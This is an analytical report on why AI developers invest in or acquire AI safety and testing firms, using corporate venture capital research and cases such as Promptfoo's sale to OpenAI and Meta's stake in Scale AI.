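Goodfire is partly a complement to Anthropic and partly a substitute. Its tools might make AI models more useful to customers, but its researchers also do work that Anthropic does in-house. The 2025 round looks like Hellmann's arrangement for a strong substitute, in which a venture firm leads and the corporation takes a smaller part. But that arrangement protects the entrepreneur only if the lead investor is independent, and the lead investor, Menlo Ventures, had far more money in Anthropic than in Goodfire. Red Queen Bio is more clearly a complement,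 because it plans to use leading AI models in its work and is therefore a potential customer. OpenAI led its round, as the theory would suggest. Two cases can't confirm the theory, and Anthropic may simply have wanted to make a small investment.

Strategic investors can also be too forgiving. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that a company with a strategic interest in a start-up finds it hard to threaten to stop funding if the founders perform badly. This is a drawback if the founders aren't working hard, but it could help a field like interpretability, where useful results may take longer than an ordinary investor would wait.

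### The fear of being squeezed

Start-ups also have to consider what a larger partner might do once they have built something valuable. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied how Intel handled this problem. Intel's chips sold better when other companies made good products to go with them, and Intel believed it lacked the skills to enter all those markets itself. But those companies had good reason to hold back, because Intel could squeeze their profits after they had invested. Gawer and Henderson found that Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its promises not to do this believable.

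Large AI developers face the same difficulty, because they can't build every testing and security tool themselves but can enter any one of these markets quickly. Anthropic already sells its own code-checking product, and OpenAI is adding security testing to its business platform. A minority stake gives a testing firm only a little reassurance, since a developer that owns 10% of the firm bears a tenth of any profit the firm loses to it but keeps all the profit from its own competing product. A promise to keep the firm's data away from the developer's product teams would probably reassure the firm more.

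Competition from a large company doesn't always discourage others. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examined 6,620 apps around the time Google launched its own photo app on Android in 2015. Google's entry was associated with a substantial increase in innovation by other app makers. But photo apps were an established consumer market with many developers, so small firms that sell AI safety tools to a few large customers may react differently.

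### Other motives and the evidence they would leave

Developers could have several other reasons to buy a stake, and each would leave different evidence.

| Motive | What the developer hopes for | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Early sight of technology | To learn about new methods before rivals do | Information rights or a board observer; a high share price; similar features later in its own products |
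| An option to buy | To learn about the firm now and decide on a purchase later | A right to hear about or match rival bids; purchases of firms it already part-owns |
| Access to staff | To meet and recruit specialists | More of the firm's people leaving for the investor than for similar developers |
| Reputation | To appear responsible | Prominent announcements, small sums and little contact afterwards |
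| Readiness for regulation | To have accepted tests in place before laws demand them | Investments shortly before new rules; use of the firm's reports in official filings |
| Influence over how models are judged | Favourable tests or softer findings | Control over test questions or publication; tests on which its own models do unusually well |

An investor's early sight of a start-up's technology can harm the start-up, and this has led to public disputes. Masulis and Nahata give the example of CCBN.com, an investor-communications company that in 2002 accused its largest shareholder, Thomson, of using confidential information from its board meetings to compete with it. The template investment contract described earlier withholds information from competitors for this reason. A developer that has negotiated an exception to that clause probably wants to learn from the firm, but outsiders would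 rarely know about the exception because such contracts are private.

A stake can also help the investor if it later tries to buy the firm. The investor knows the firm better than other bidders do, and Masulis and Nahata point out that rivals may offer less for a firm whose technology a competitor has already seen. But Benson and Ziedonis (2010), in *Corporate Venture Capital And The Returns To Acquiring Portfolio Companies*, found that companies lost significant value for their shareholders when they took over start-ups they had already invested in, even though the same companies did well when they bought other start-ups. Managers' overconfidence may partly explain the losses.

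OpenAI doesn't seem to need a stake in a firm as an option to buy it later. It agreed to buy Promptfoo outright, and The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software. Neither firm is among the three in which OpenAI or its fund is known to hold a stake.

Developers can also get outside expertise without buying shares. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside its staff, using its models to attack its defences. It announced no investment in Cathedral. A developer that buys shares presumably wants more than the researchers' help, such as a long-term relationship or a say in the firm's future.

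### How the stated reasons hold up

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for buying Promptfoo. Businesses that use AI agents need to test them, find risks and keep compliance records, and OpenAI wants to build these functions into Frontier, its platform for running AI "coworkers". This would make OpenAI similar to the single owner in the model, which sells both products together. But Promptfoo already gave away its open-source testing tool, so the purchase could not do much to reduce the price of testing for customers who used only that tool. The gain must come mostly from paying business customers, from building testing into the platform, or from the team itself. If OpenAI charged a separate fee for testing on Frontier, the pricing explanation would look weaker still.

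Anthropic's explanation for its stake in Goodfire, that interpretability is among the best ways to make powerful models understandable, is harder to check because it fits several motives. Goodfire's plans are more informative. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes a platform that works with any model and promises joint projects with leading "developers", in the plural, which would rule out an exclusive deal, at least at the start. Anthropic would have to share the benefit with its rivals, and in the model a small stake alongside other investors is about as much as such a developer would buy. A developer that mainly wanted an early look at the research or a better reputation would also buy a stake like this.

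The stated reasons for the Anthology Fund are mostly about sales. Anthropic announced the fund as a way to support start-ups "innovating broadly with Anthropic technology", and Menlo Ventures attributes most of the spending on Anthropic's models to companies that build on Claude. Giving new companies free credits is a sensible way to win more of these customers. Menlo expects even start-ups that use other companies' models to have "some key alignment with Anthropic".

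One of the fund's larger investments is hard to explain as a benefit to Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2025, the fund either increased its investment in OpenRouter or led a round in it. OpenRouter gives customers a single interface to many companies' models, which makes it easier to switch from Claude to a competitor. In Spolsky's terms, it helps turn the models into a commodity. OpenRouter may also bring Anthropic new users, but the deal looks more like an ordinary investment by Menlo in a growing company. The fund's safety holdings could be ordinary investments as well.

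Anthropic's plan with Accenture involves no shares, but it has the same free-rider problem, because Accenture's evaluators may also work for Anthropic's competitors. A developer interested only in cheaper testing would hesitate to fund evaluators that its rivals could also use. NewsBricks links the plan to growing pressure from regulators, companies and researchers, and reports that the day after the announcement Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all AI companies to give independent evaluators more access. If governments or customers demanded such access from every developer, Anthropic would have evaluators in place before its rivals, which would have to accept the same cost and scrutiny. Without that demand, Anthropic would be paying for checks that its competitors could skip.

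## What do studies of other industries show about minority stakes?

Nobody has compared AI safety firms that took investment from a developer with similar firms that didn't, and there are still too few of these firms for such a study. Researchers have studied corporate venture capital in older industries for decades, mostly using American start-ups of the 1980s and 1990s in drugs, electronics, telecommunications and software. They have asked whether corporate money helps start-ups invent, what the corporation learns, and when founders refuse it because they fear the investor will copy their ideas.

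Most of these researchers measure invention by counting patents, and judge a patent's importance by how often later patents cite it. Patents are convenient to study because they are public and dated, but they are a poor measure of invention in AI safety tools, whose makers often publish their methods or give the software away.

### Do start-ups invent more with corporate money?

*Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) covers 2,129 start-ups that raised venture capital and went public between 1980 and 2004. In the years around their listing, the 462 backed by corporate investors obtained an average of 4.0 patents a year, compared with 1.6 for those with only independent venture investors.

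This gap could appear even if corporate money and advice don't make start-ups more inventive, because corporations may choose start-ups that would have patented more anyway. Economists call this the selection problem. Suppose a corporation looks at ten start-ups, five of which would produce four patents a year and five of which would produce two, with or without its investment. If it backs the better five, they will patent twice as much as the others. The cleanest test would assign investors to start-ups at random, which nobody can do in practice.

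Chemmanur and colleagues first used a regression to compare firms while allowing for measurable differences such as size, age, profitability and research spending. They then matched each corporate-backed firm with the independently backed firms that most resembled it. They admit that this matching has a weakness. Private firms don't publish accounts, so the researchers could only match firms as they were when they went public, by which time a corporate investor might already have changed them.

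Their remaining method, difference-in-differences, compares how much firms change after their first funding round. If a start-up with corporate money goes from one patent a year to four, and one without it goes from one to three, the method attributes the extra patent a year to the corporate investor. It also let the researchers include start-ups that failed, stayed private or sold themselves to another company.

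| Method | Start-ups compared | Extra patents among corporate-backed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Firms that went public | 27% in the three years before the listing; 45% in the four years from the listing year |
| Matching | Similar firms that went public | 25% to 40% before; 38% to 60% after |
| Difference-in-differences | All venture-backed firms, including failures | No clear difference one year after the first funding; about 7.5% after five years |

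The difference-in-differences estimate is by far the smallest. It covers patents in a single year, while the other methods add up several years, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But it handles selection best and is the most relevant to a young firm that doesn't know whether it will ever go public. Start-ups that their investors eventually wrote off showed no measurable gain.

Even this method can't rule out that corporations are good at spotting start-ups that are about to take off, as Chemmanur and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't separate the effect of a corporation's expertise from the effect of its money. Corporations tended to join larger funding rounds, and the firms they backed spent more on research, so extra money from any investor may have produced some of the gain.

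The gains came mainly in drugs, medical instruments and chemicals, and in computers, communications and electrical equipment. Corporate-backed firms had no advantage in software and internet applications, the group most AI safety firms would belong to. Software firms patented less in that period, so patent counts might miss a real benefit. Still, these results give no reason to expect a 27% or 45% improvement at a firm that sells testing software.

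### What a corporation can offer besides money

Start-ups gained more when a corporate investor came from their own industry. In the three years before going public, start-ups with such an investor produced 44% more patents than independently backed firms, while those whose corporate investors all came from other industries had no statistically clear advantage. *Do Corporate Venture Capitalists Add Value to Start-Up Firms?* (Ivanov and Xie, 2010) similarly found that corporate investors add value only when the start-up fits the parent company's strategy.

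Chemmanur and colleagues also found that corporate investors waited about two months longer than independent investors before they stopped funding start-ups that eventually failed. Independent venture funds usually have to close after ten years and pay their managers a share of the profits. Corporate funds have no fixed end date, and most pay their managers a salary and a bonus, so a slow project costs those managers less. The finding fits the theory that strategic investors are reluctant to cut off funding, and suggests that this reluctance can help inventors.

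Alvarez-Garrido and Dushnitsky (2016) examined 545 American biotechnology start-ups founded between 1990 and 2003. The corporate-backed ones innovated more, but the size of the difference depended on their access to the corporation's assets and on whether their products needed approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. A large drug company has laboratories and experience with regulators that a venture firm usually can't supply.

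Park and Steensma (2012) found much the same in *When does corporate venture capital add value for new ventures?*, a study of computer, semiconductor and wireless start-ups. Corporate money helped most when a firm needed specialised assets or faced an uncertain market. They also note that close ties to one corporation may keep a start-up from working with others that have useful assets.

A developer can offer an AI safety firm access to unreleased models and their internal workings, much as a drug company can offer a biotechnology firm the use of its laboratories. An interpretability firm can study any model that is free to download, but it can't study Claude's internal workings without Anthropic's cooperation. If the biotechnology results apply to AI, firms that need this kind of access should benefit most from a developer's investment. But developers also give deep access to evaluators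 in which they own no shares, such as METR, so a stake helps only if it brings access that a contract wouldn't. The drawback that Park and Steensma describe is likely to be greater in AI, because so few companies build leading models.

### Early money and the chance of staying independent

The age at which a start-up takes corporate money may also matter. *Two Faces of Early Corporate Venture Capital Funding* (Kim and Park, 2017) covers 473 American start-ups in information and communications technology that received venture funding between 1990 and 2006. Those that took corporate money in their first three years had an expected 3.18 patents a year, compared with 0.42 for those that took it later and 0.53 for those with only independent investors. But the firms with early corporate money were 63% less likely to go public.

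To deal with selection, Kim and Park used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects whether a start-up receives early corporate money but doesn't otherwise affect the firm's outcome. Comparing start-ups that differ only in the instrument should separate the effect of the money from that of the start-up's quality. The method works only if the instrument meets both conditions, and such instruments are hard to find.

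A sixfold difference in patenting seems too large to come from money and advice alone, especially compared with the estimates of Chemmanur and colleagues. Other results are mixed. Kim and Park cite a study of medical device makers that found no significant effect of corporate funding on innovation.

The result on stock market listings may be due to the fact that a public company must disclose more about its technology and answer to other shareholders, which gives a corporate investor that wants to learn from a start-up reason to prefer that it stay private. Very young firms are also easier to influence, and may build their habits around research while neglecting what else they need to survive on their own. The effect was stronger for first-time founders, who may be less able to resist an investor's wishes.

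Goodfire, Valthos and Red Queen Bio all took money from a developer, or from a fund linked to one, in their seed rounds. If they follow the same pattern, they will do more research than they otherwise would and be less likely to become independent public companies. The extra research might benefit the whole field even if larger companies eventually acquire the three firms.

*Dumb money or smart money*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies' results), finds that when corporations take minority stakes in start-ups, the start-ups capture significantly less value than the corporations do.

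### What the investor learns

The management researchers Dushnitsky and Lenox reported in 2005 that corporations that invest in start-ups tend to become more inventive. The selection problem applies here too, because inventive corporations may be more interested in start-ups.

Ma, in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, found that the typical investor was becoming less innovative. He studied 381 corporate venture programmes that American public companies started between 1980 and 2006. In the three years before starting one, the companies' patent applications fell by an average of 7%, while those of comparable companies rose by 12%. A large drop in applications (one standard deviation) raised the chance of starting a programme that year by about a quarter.

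Bad managers might both damage a company's research and waste money on start-ups, so Ma looked for a cause of decline that managers didn't control. He took all the outside patents a company had cited, as a record of the knowledge it relied on, and counted how often other companies still cited them. Falling citations meant the technology was going out of date, as when the disk drive industry moves to a new size and a maker of the old size falls behind. Citations to these patents fell by 29% in the three years before a company started a programme, compared with 8% at other companies. The link between declining research and new programmes remained when Ma used only the part of the decline that this ageing explained.

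The companies then invested in start-ups that worked in similar technical areas but drew on knowledge the companies lacked. To test whether the companies learned from these investments, Ma compared each investor and start-up with similar pairs that had no investment between them. After the investment, the chance that the company's patents would cite the start-up's rose by about 20 percentage points more than in the comparison pairs. The companies had not cited these start-ups unusually often beforehand, which makes it less likely that they were just backing firms whose technology they already used. They learned from failed start-ups as well as successful ones.

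The results suggest that a minority stake moves knowledge towards the investor, even though the investor doesn't control the firm. A corporation that cites a start-up's patent hasn't necessarily taken anything from it, because the patent is public and the start-up may welcome the attention or earn licence fees. *Learning from Startups* (2009), a study of 40 makers of telecommunications equipment, reports that companies that invested in a moderately varied set of start-ups created the most knowledge in areas new to them. The companies benefited more from this variety when the start-ups had written down what they knew.

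Large AI developers differ from the companies in Ma's sample because their own research is advancing very quickly. They seem unlikely to be buying stakes in safety firms to remedy failing research, so Ma's account of why companies invest may not apply to them. His evidence on what happens after companies invest is more useful, since a successful company can also learn from a start-up.

Ma also found that half of the programmes lasted four years or less. Companies tended to stop making new investments once their own innovation recovered, and poor results from the start-ups didn't explain the closures. If the Anthology Fund lasted four years, the median, it would stop backing new companies in mid-2028. A safety firm should plan for the possibility that a developer won't join its later rounds.

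Few of the stakes led to a full purchase. Fewer than a fifth of the corporate investors ever bought a start-up they had backed, and those that did bought less than 5% of the start-ups in their portfolios. Benson and Ziedonis found that one in five start-ups bought by 61 leading corporate investors already belonged to the buyer's portfolio. These findings are compatible because the first measures the share of a portfolio that was bought, while the second measures the share of purchases that came from the portfolio. For example, a corporation with 100 stakes that bought four of those firms and 16 others would have bought 4% of its portfolio, and 20% of its purchases would have come from there. The share of the portfolio bought is more relevant to a start-up deciding whether to accept an investment.

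### Why some investments never happen

The findings so far cover only start-ups that accepted corporate money. Those with the most to lose from it may have refused, and databases of completed deals don't record refusals.

A corporation usually wants to know how an invention works before it invests, but a founder who explains it risks having the corporation copy it without investing. Strong patents reduce that risk. *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition* (Dushnitsky and Shaver, 2009) tested this reasoning on 1,646 start-ups funded during the 1990s. Where legal protection for inventions was weak, a corporation was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry. Where protection was strong, it was more likely to do so. Start-ups in a corporation's own industry, which it understands best, therefore most need legal protection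 before they can deal with it.

This also affects how to read the research on patenting. If start-ups with valuable, unprotected ideas avoid investment from corporations in their own industry, the ones that accept it are those that thought it was safe. They may really benefit on average, but a firm that is easy to copy could do badly if it accepted the same offer.

In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt studied the choice of investor from the founder's side, using data on 701 technology start-ups and their 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. Every start-up had raised money from professional investors, so the researchers assumed that founders had some choice about whom to accept. Corporations took part in about one round in five, and 55% of the start-ups had a corporate investor at some point.

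Founders took investment from corporations when they needed something that was hard to get elsewhere. Raising an unusually large sum (one standard deviation above the average) increased the chance of a corporate investor by 10%. Working in an industry with large manufacturing needs increased it by 4%. Needing help with marketing made no clear difference, perhaps because a sales agreement can meet that need without giving up shares. One founder let a large corporation resell her company's product but refused to let it invest.

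The strength of patent protection in a start-up's industry had no significant effect in this study. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Dushnitsky and Shaver, because Katila and colleagues counted investments by any corporation, while Dushnitsky and Shaver separated out those by corporations in the start-up's own industry, where copying is the greatest danger. Strong patents also reassure founders but may put off corporations that hoped to use the technology, and the two effects could cancel out.

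Katila and colleagues found that start-ups relied on secrecy and timing to protect themselves from corporate investors. A firm that waits until a later round to take corporate money has a finished product, settled plans and other investors who can defend it. One venture capitalist they interviewed warned that a start-up that accepts corporate money too early "becomes a development arm for the corporation". A former head of Sun Microsystems' venture arm said that the interests of a corporation and a start-up "are seldom, if ever, aligned".

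Some corporate investors also said they preferred not to sit on a start-up's board. A director must act in the start-up's interests, so staying off the board left investors freer to pursue their own. An investor without a board seat may therefore still have plans for the technology, although founders often present the absence of a seat as a sign of independence.

Waiting may be especially important for firms that can't afford lawyers. *The Interplay of Legal Temporal and Social Defenses* (Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, 2012) points out that legal protection costs money and may work less well for poor firms and in industries where inventions have weak legal protection. Waiting has no upfront legal cost, but a firm that is running out of cash may not be able to do it.

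### How far the findings apply to AI safety firms

Much of the money described earlier wouldn't count as corporate venture capital in these studies. Chemmanur and colleagues excluded funds that had several corporate parents or got their money from financial companies or partnerships. This would probably exclude the Anthology Fund and the first OpenAI Startup Fund, leaving only Anthropic's direct stake in Goodfire and OpenAI's in Red Queen Bio. A fund that has to earn a return for outside investors may also be less able to wait for results, and investors' patience seems to have helped start-ups in other industries.

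The evidence on patents helps explain which firms developers have backed. Safety tools are mostly software and published methods, which are hard to protect, so Dushnitsky and Shaver's results suggest there would be few deals between developers and firms that do the same work as their own staff. Goodfire is the clearest exception among the six, since most of the others work on problems such as biodefence and phishing. But six firms are too few to be conclusive, and testing firms have other reasons to refuse a developer's money, including their need to look neutral.

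A developer can read an open-source firm's code without buying a stake, so such a firm risks less from disclosure than a typical start-up. A stake matters for learning what the firm keeps private, such as unfinished research, customers' problems, or test questions. Unlike a drug patent, which still protects its owner after an investor has studied it, a confidential set of test questions loses much of its value once the developer has seen it.

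Staff are even harder to protect. Ma found that corporate investors replaced an unusually large number of their inventors around the time they began investing, and that the new inventors concentrated on applying knowledge that was new to the company. A small AI safety firm's researchers understand its methods best, and developers already compete to hire them. Contracts that stop employees from joining a rival could slow this hiring, but California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce them. Secrecy, one of the defences that Katila and colleagues found most useful, is therefore weak when the investor can hire the person who knows the secret.

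In most of the industries above, a start-up that quarrelled with its corporate investor could still sell to others and get its materials elsewhere. If a testing firm's investor is also its customer and supplies the models it tests, a quarrel could end both that revenue and the firm's access to the models. Adaptive Security has thousands of potential business customers, which makes it much more like the start-ups in the older studies, so their findings probably apply better to it than to a firm that tests models for a handful of developers.

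Comparable evidence on safety firms won't be available before 2029. Chemmanur and colleagues followed start-ups for five years after their first funding, and the earliest developer-linked stake in a safety firm dates from August 2024. Even then, with six firms, the results would depend heavily on what happened to one or two.

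## What happens when a developer buys the firm?

A developer with a minority stake can advise a small firm, learn from it and sometimes block its decisions. A developer that buys the whole firm can also decide whether to keep selling its product, whether to maintain any code the firm released for free, and whether to keep serving the developer's rivals. It can pay staff to stay but can't force them to. Outsiders can sometimes see these four outcomes within weeks of a deal, long before anyone could measure the deal's effect on innovation.

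Economists have found several ways that buying a firm can harm people other than the buyer and the seller. Their evidence comes from the drug industry, social media and American technology firms in general, so it applies to safety tooling only where the same incentives exist.

### Do acquired staff stay?

Developers that buy a small firm for its people may not keep them for long. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records of individual employees to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their high-tech start-up with regular hires at the same kind of company. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, according to Somers in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*.

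Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires chose their employer, while most acquired workers had no say in the sale. Some of them presumably joined a start-up because they didn't want to work for a large company. Some departures may also have been dismissals, since a company that buys a start-up for its engineers rarely needs its finance team.

The mismatch could be worse in AI safety, where some researchers choose an outside evaluator because they don't want to work for a developer. But large developers can offer these researchers unreleased models to study and far more computing power, which a typical buyer in Kim's data could not. Departures hurt a buyer that paid for a team, but they aren't a loss for the field if the people who leave start or join other testing firms.

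### Buying a team to keep it from a rival

A developer might buy a team it can't use well. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two rival companies that could each buy a start-up working in an unrelated market. Neither company wants the start-up's product, and the purchase removes no competitor, so competition authorities would normally have little concern. Each company may still buy the start-up to stop the other from getting its people.

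In a hypothetical example, a testing team creates $10 million of value on its own but would create only $7 million inside either of two developers. Its owners won't sell for less than $10 million, so a developer with no rival would not buy it. But each developer would lose $5 million if the other bought it, because the rival's models would improve.

A developer that expects its rival to bid is better off buying the team for $10 million, and losing $3 million on the deal, than losing $5 million by letting the rival buy it. It would pay up to $12 million. If both developers reason this way, one of them buys the team, and both end up poorer than if neither had bid. The team then produces $7 million of value instead of $10 million.

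Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. They show that it can leave consumers worse off and make jobs less stable for the acquired firm's employees.

Talent hoarding seems to fit safety and evaluation firms best of the mechanisms in this research. These firms don't compete to sell general-purpose models, but developers want the same few hundred specialists. The model doesn't show how often hoarding happens, though. A developer can also recruit a firm's researchers one at a time without paying its shareholders, and buying the firm wouldn't stop a rival from hiring the same people a year later. Hoarding is most plausible when a team is worth much more together than its members are separately. Evidence of it would include several developers bidding for one team and the buyer then giving that team little to do.

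### Buying a product to stop it

Companies sometimes buy a firm to shut down its product. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer acquisitions*, looked for such purchases in the drug industry, where records show which projects each company is developing and when work on them stops. Their data cover more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies, according to their summary for Microeconomic Insights.

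Cunningham and colleagues compared drugs whose buyer already sold one that treated the same disease in the same way with similar drugs whose buyer had no such overlap. After the purchase, the overlapping drugs were about 23% less likely to continue in development. The difference was concentrated in markets with little competition, where the buyer had the most profit to protect. They estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of drug company acquisitions, or about 50 a year, are "killer acquisitions".

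Suppose a company's existing drug earns $100 million. A start-up could spend $30 million to develop a similar drug that would earn $60 million, $50 million of it taken from the existing drug. The start-up would go ahead, because it would make a $30 million profit. If the larger company bought the start-up, finishing the drug would mean spending $30 million to gain only $10 million in new sales, so it would shelve the drug. It would pay up to $50 million for the start-up, which would accept anything above $30 million.

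Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether buyers dropped the overlapping drugs because the drugs were worse, or because the buyers wanted the start-up's scientists for other projects. They found that neither explanation accounted for the result.

A developer has no such reason to shelve a tool that makes its models easier to sell. The incentive exists only if the small firm's work costs the developer money, as some safety work does. For example, a firm might publish tests that regularly show a developer's model to be less secure than its rivals', and a developer that bought the firm could let those tests lapse. A developer might also buy a tool that competes with one of its own.

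Outsiders would find it harder to detect an abandoned project in AI than in medicine. Drug companies have to register their trials, while a testing firm can stop updating a benchmark without telling anyone. Open-source code gives users some protection, because anyone can copy it and carry on the work.

### The kill zone

Buying one firm can also affect others. According to ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, some venture capitalists told a US House antitrust subcommittee that they avoid funding start-ups in the "kill zone", their term for the area close to a dominant platform's business.

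*Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) argues that the prospect of being bought by a platform can discourage investment in startups, even if the platform does nothing hostile. A new social app needs early users, and switching to it takes effort. If people expect a platform such as Facebook to buy the app and absorb its best features, they can wait and get those features without switching. The app therefore attracts fewer users, which makes it worth less to a buyer and gives investors less reason to fund the next one.

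Venture investment in a product area fell by more than 40% on average in the three years after Google or Facebook bought a start-up there, according to a study of nine such purchases reported by Chicago Booth. When other companies made the purchases, investment in the area grew by more than 40%. Nine deals is a very small sample, and Google and Facebook may have bought start-ups in areas that had already peaked.

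The theory depends on products that become more useful as more people join, and most testing software doesn't. A bank gains little when other banks use the same red-teaming tool. But the part about waiting could still apply. A business that expects OpenAI to build good testing into its platform may put off buying a separate product, which would make it harder for the start-ups selling such products to raise money.

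So far there is no sign that OpenAI's announcement that it would buy Promptfoo has reduced investment in similar firms. Gray Swan and Alice, which both sell attacks on AI models, raised large rounds within six months of the announcement. But investment in AI was growing quickly in general, so the field might have attracted even more money without the purchase.

### Promptfoo after the sale

Promptfoo started in April 2023 as an open-source project, and its founders, Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo, turned it into a company the following year. Its software runs the same test cases on several models and shows the answers side by side. It can also attack a customer's AI application to find weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which instructions in the text an application reads hijack it.

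The company had raised $23.6 million from investors including Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, $18.4 million of it in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Published valuations differ, at $86 million and $119 million. The gap is larger than the July round, so confusion between pre-money and post-money valuations can't explain all of it. The companies did not disclose what OpenAI paid or the other terms of the sale, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

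When Promptfoo's founders announced its sale to OpenAI on 9 March 2026, the firm had 23 staff. Webster and D'Angelo reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month. They and OpenAI also reported users at more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies. That figure counts any company where a team relies on the tool, even the free version, so the number of paying customers may be much smaller.

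On the same day, OpenAI announced its plans for Frontier and the open-source tool, and Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep serving customers and supporting many companies' models. Neither announcement gave an end date for these promises or committed OpenAI to selling the paid product separately to new customers.

Promptfoo's code is still maintained. A week after the announcement, Promptfoo posted a notice that it had joined OpenAI and would keep the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. OpenAI could release later versions on stricter terms, but it can't withdraw the licence from versions people already have.

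The project published a release on 28 May 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open-source software. A Russian guide, electrikman.ru's *Promptfoo*, uses a later version, 0.123.1. The project's page listed 8,187 code changes by April, and Ecosyste.ms counted 8,907 by June. That is roughly 360 more a month, about the same as the average for the previous year, although the two sites may count changes slightly differently.

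It is harder to tell whether outsiders still contribute. According to Ecosyste.ms, 298 accounts had changed the code at some point by June, 152 of them in the past year, but most of that year came before the sale. The two founders made 62% of all the changes, and automated accounts made at least another 17%. Promptfoo's code was open to everyone, but most of the work was done by a handful of people who now work for OpenAI.

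**Does it still support rival models?** The *Anthropic* section of Promptfoo's manual lists 18 current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's latest. It also explains how to access Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An owner that wanted to push users towards its own models could have let these pages go out of date.

Some customers may leave after the acquisition. Sacra's investment research note *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that businesses using several companies' models may now prefer a tester that doesn't belong to one of them. Promptfoo's software still works with all the major models, so Sacra's concern is about trust during purchasing. A company's security team has to defend its choice of tester to auditors and managers, which is harder if OpenAI owns the tester and the team is comparing OpenAI's models with others.

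OpenAI already had a testing service, Evals, that competed with Promptfoo and ran on OpenAI's own platform. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo instead. It scheduled the shutdown for 30 November, according to OpenAI's *Working with evals*.

OpenAI kept the overlapping project it had bought and dropped its own, whereas companies in the drug study tended to drop the one they had bought. Users of Evals also got a more portable tool, because Promptfoo stores tests in a file they can keep with their code and run on their own computers. Switching took some work, though. The official guide covers recreating each test by hand, and a user called cboisen, in *Deprecation notice*, couldn't find the export button that an instruction had mentioned.

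Before the sale, OpenAI and an independent company each offered a testing tool. Only one of those tools remains, and OpenAI owns it. Users now have a better-supported product, but they have lost an independent supplier.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale mainly sells training data. Its contractors write, label and rank examples that developers use to improve their models. Scale also does some of the work of an evaluation firm by publishing benchmarks and rankings of models.

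Meta was formally a minority investor in Scale, and its shares reportedly carried no votes. But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI group, and a few colleagues went with him. He kept his seat on Scale's board. Investors use the term "reverse acquihire" for deals in which a large company takes a start-up's leaders or technology but the start-up continues to exist. Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* argues that large technology companies use these deals to avoid the cost and complication of a full acquisition.

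Meta's rivals reacted within days. Google, Scale's largest customer, had reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with the firm that year but began arranging to move the work elsewhere. OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale, and xAI reportedly paused some projects. Competing data suppliers such as Surge AI and Mercor sought the business Scale was losing.

A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly.

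Some of these losses might have happened without Meta's investment. OpenAI had started reducing its work with Scale before the deal, and developers were already moving towards suppliers with more specialised experts. The speed of Google's reaction is harder to explain without the deal. Developers' orders for training data show what they are trying to improve, and contractors sometimes see prototypes of unreleased models. Google had little reason to share that information with a company that Meta half owned and whose former chief executive now ran Meta's AI work.

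A firm that tests unreleased models learns even more about its customers. Suppose four developers each provide a quarter of a testing firm's revenue, and one of them buys 49% of the firm. If the other three leave, the investor would have to quadruple its purchases to keep the firm the same size. The firm would then depend on its investor almost as much as a subsidiary depends on its parent company.

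Meta bought a very large share of Scale and hired its chief executive at the same time, so we can't tell which of the two drove customers away, or how small a stake must be before rivals stop worrying. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire's 2025 round was a small fraction of the size of Meta's, and Goodfire's leaders stayed at the firm.

### Purchases that closed the product

Other small suppliers of testing and monitoring tools shut down their products after a large developer took their staff. Context.ai, which helped businesses analyse and evaluate their AI applications, joined OpenAI in April 2025 and wound down its product. Anthropic hired Humanloop's founders and much of its team in August 2025 without buying the company's technology. Humanloop's platform, which businesses used to test and manage their instructions to AI models, closed the next month.

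OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune, whose software tracks a model's progress during training. OpenAI was already a customer. Neptune told its other customers that its service would close within a few months, so they lost a tool that OpenAI could continue to use.

These deals look more like acqui-hires than killer acquisitions. The developers wanted the people, or in Neptune's case a tool for their own research, and had no reason to fear the products. Customers of the hosted services still lost them, as they would have after a killer acquisition, because a hosted service runs on the supplier's computers and stops when the supplier turns it off. By contrast, Promptfoo's users had the code, and OpenAI had a reason to keep 130,000 monthly users happy.

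Security companies have bought AI testing firms too. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Zscaler bought SPLX. Sacra suggests Protect AI and SPLX as neutral alternatives to Promptfoo, although both had already been bought. They are neutral in Sacra's sense because their owners don't compete to sell leading general-purpose models. Security companies earn more if their products cover every model their customers use. They may favour their own security platforms, which is different from favouring one developer's AI.

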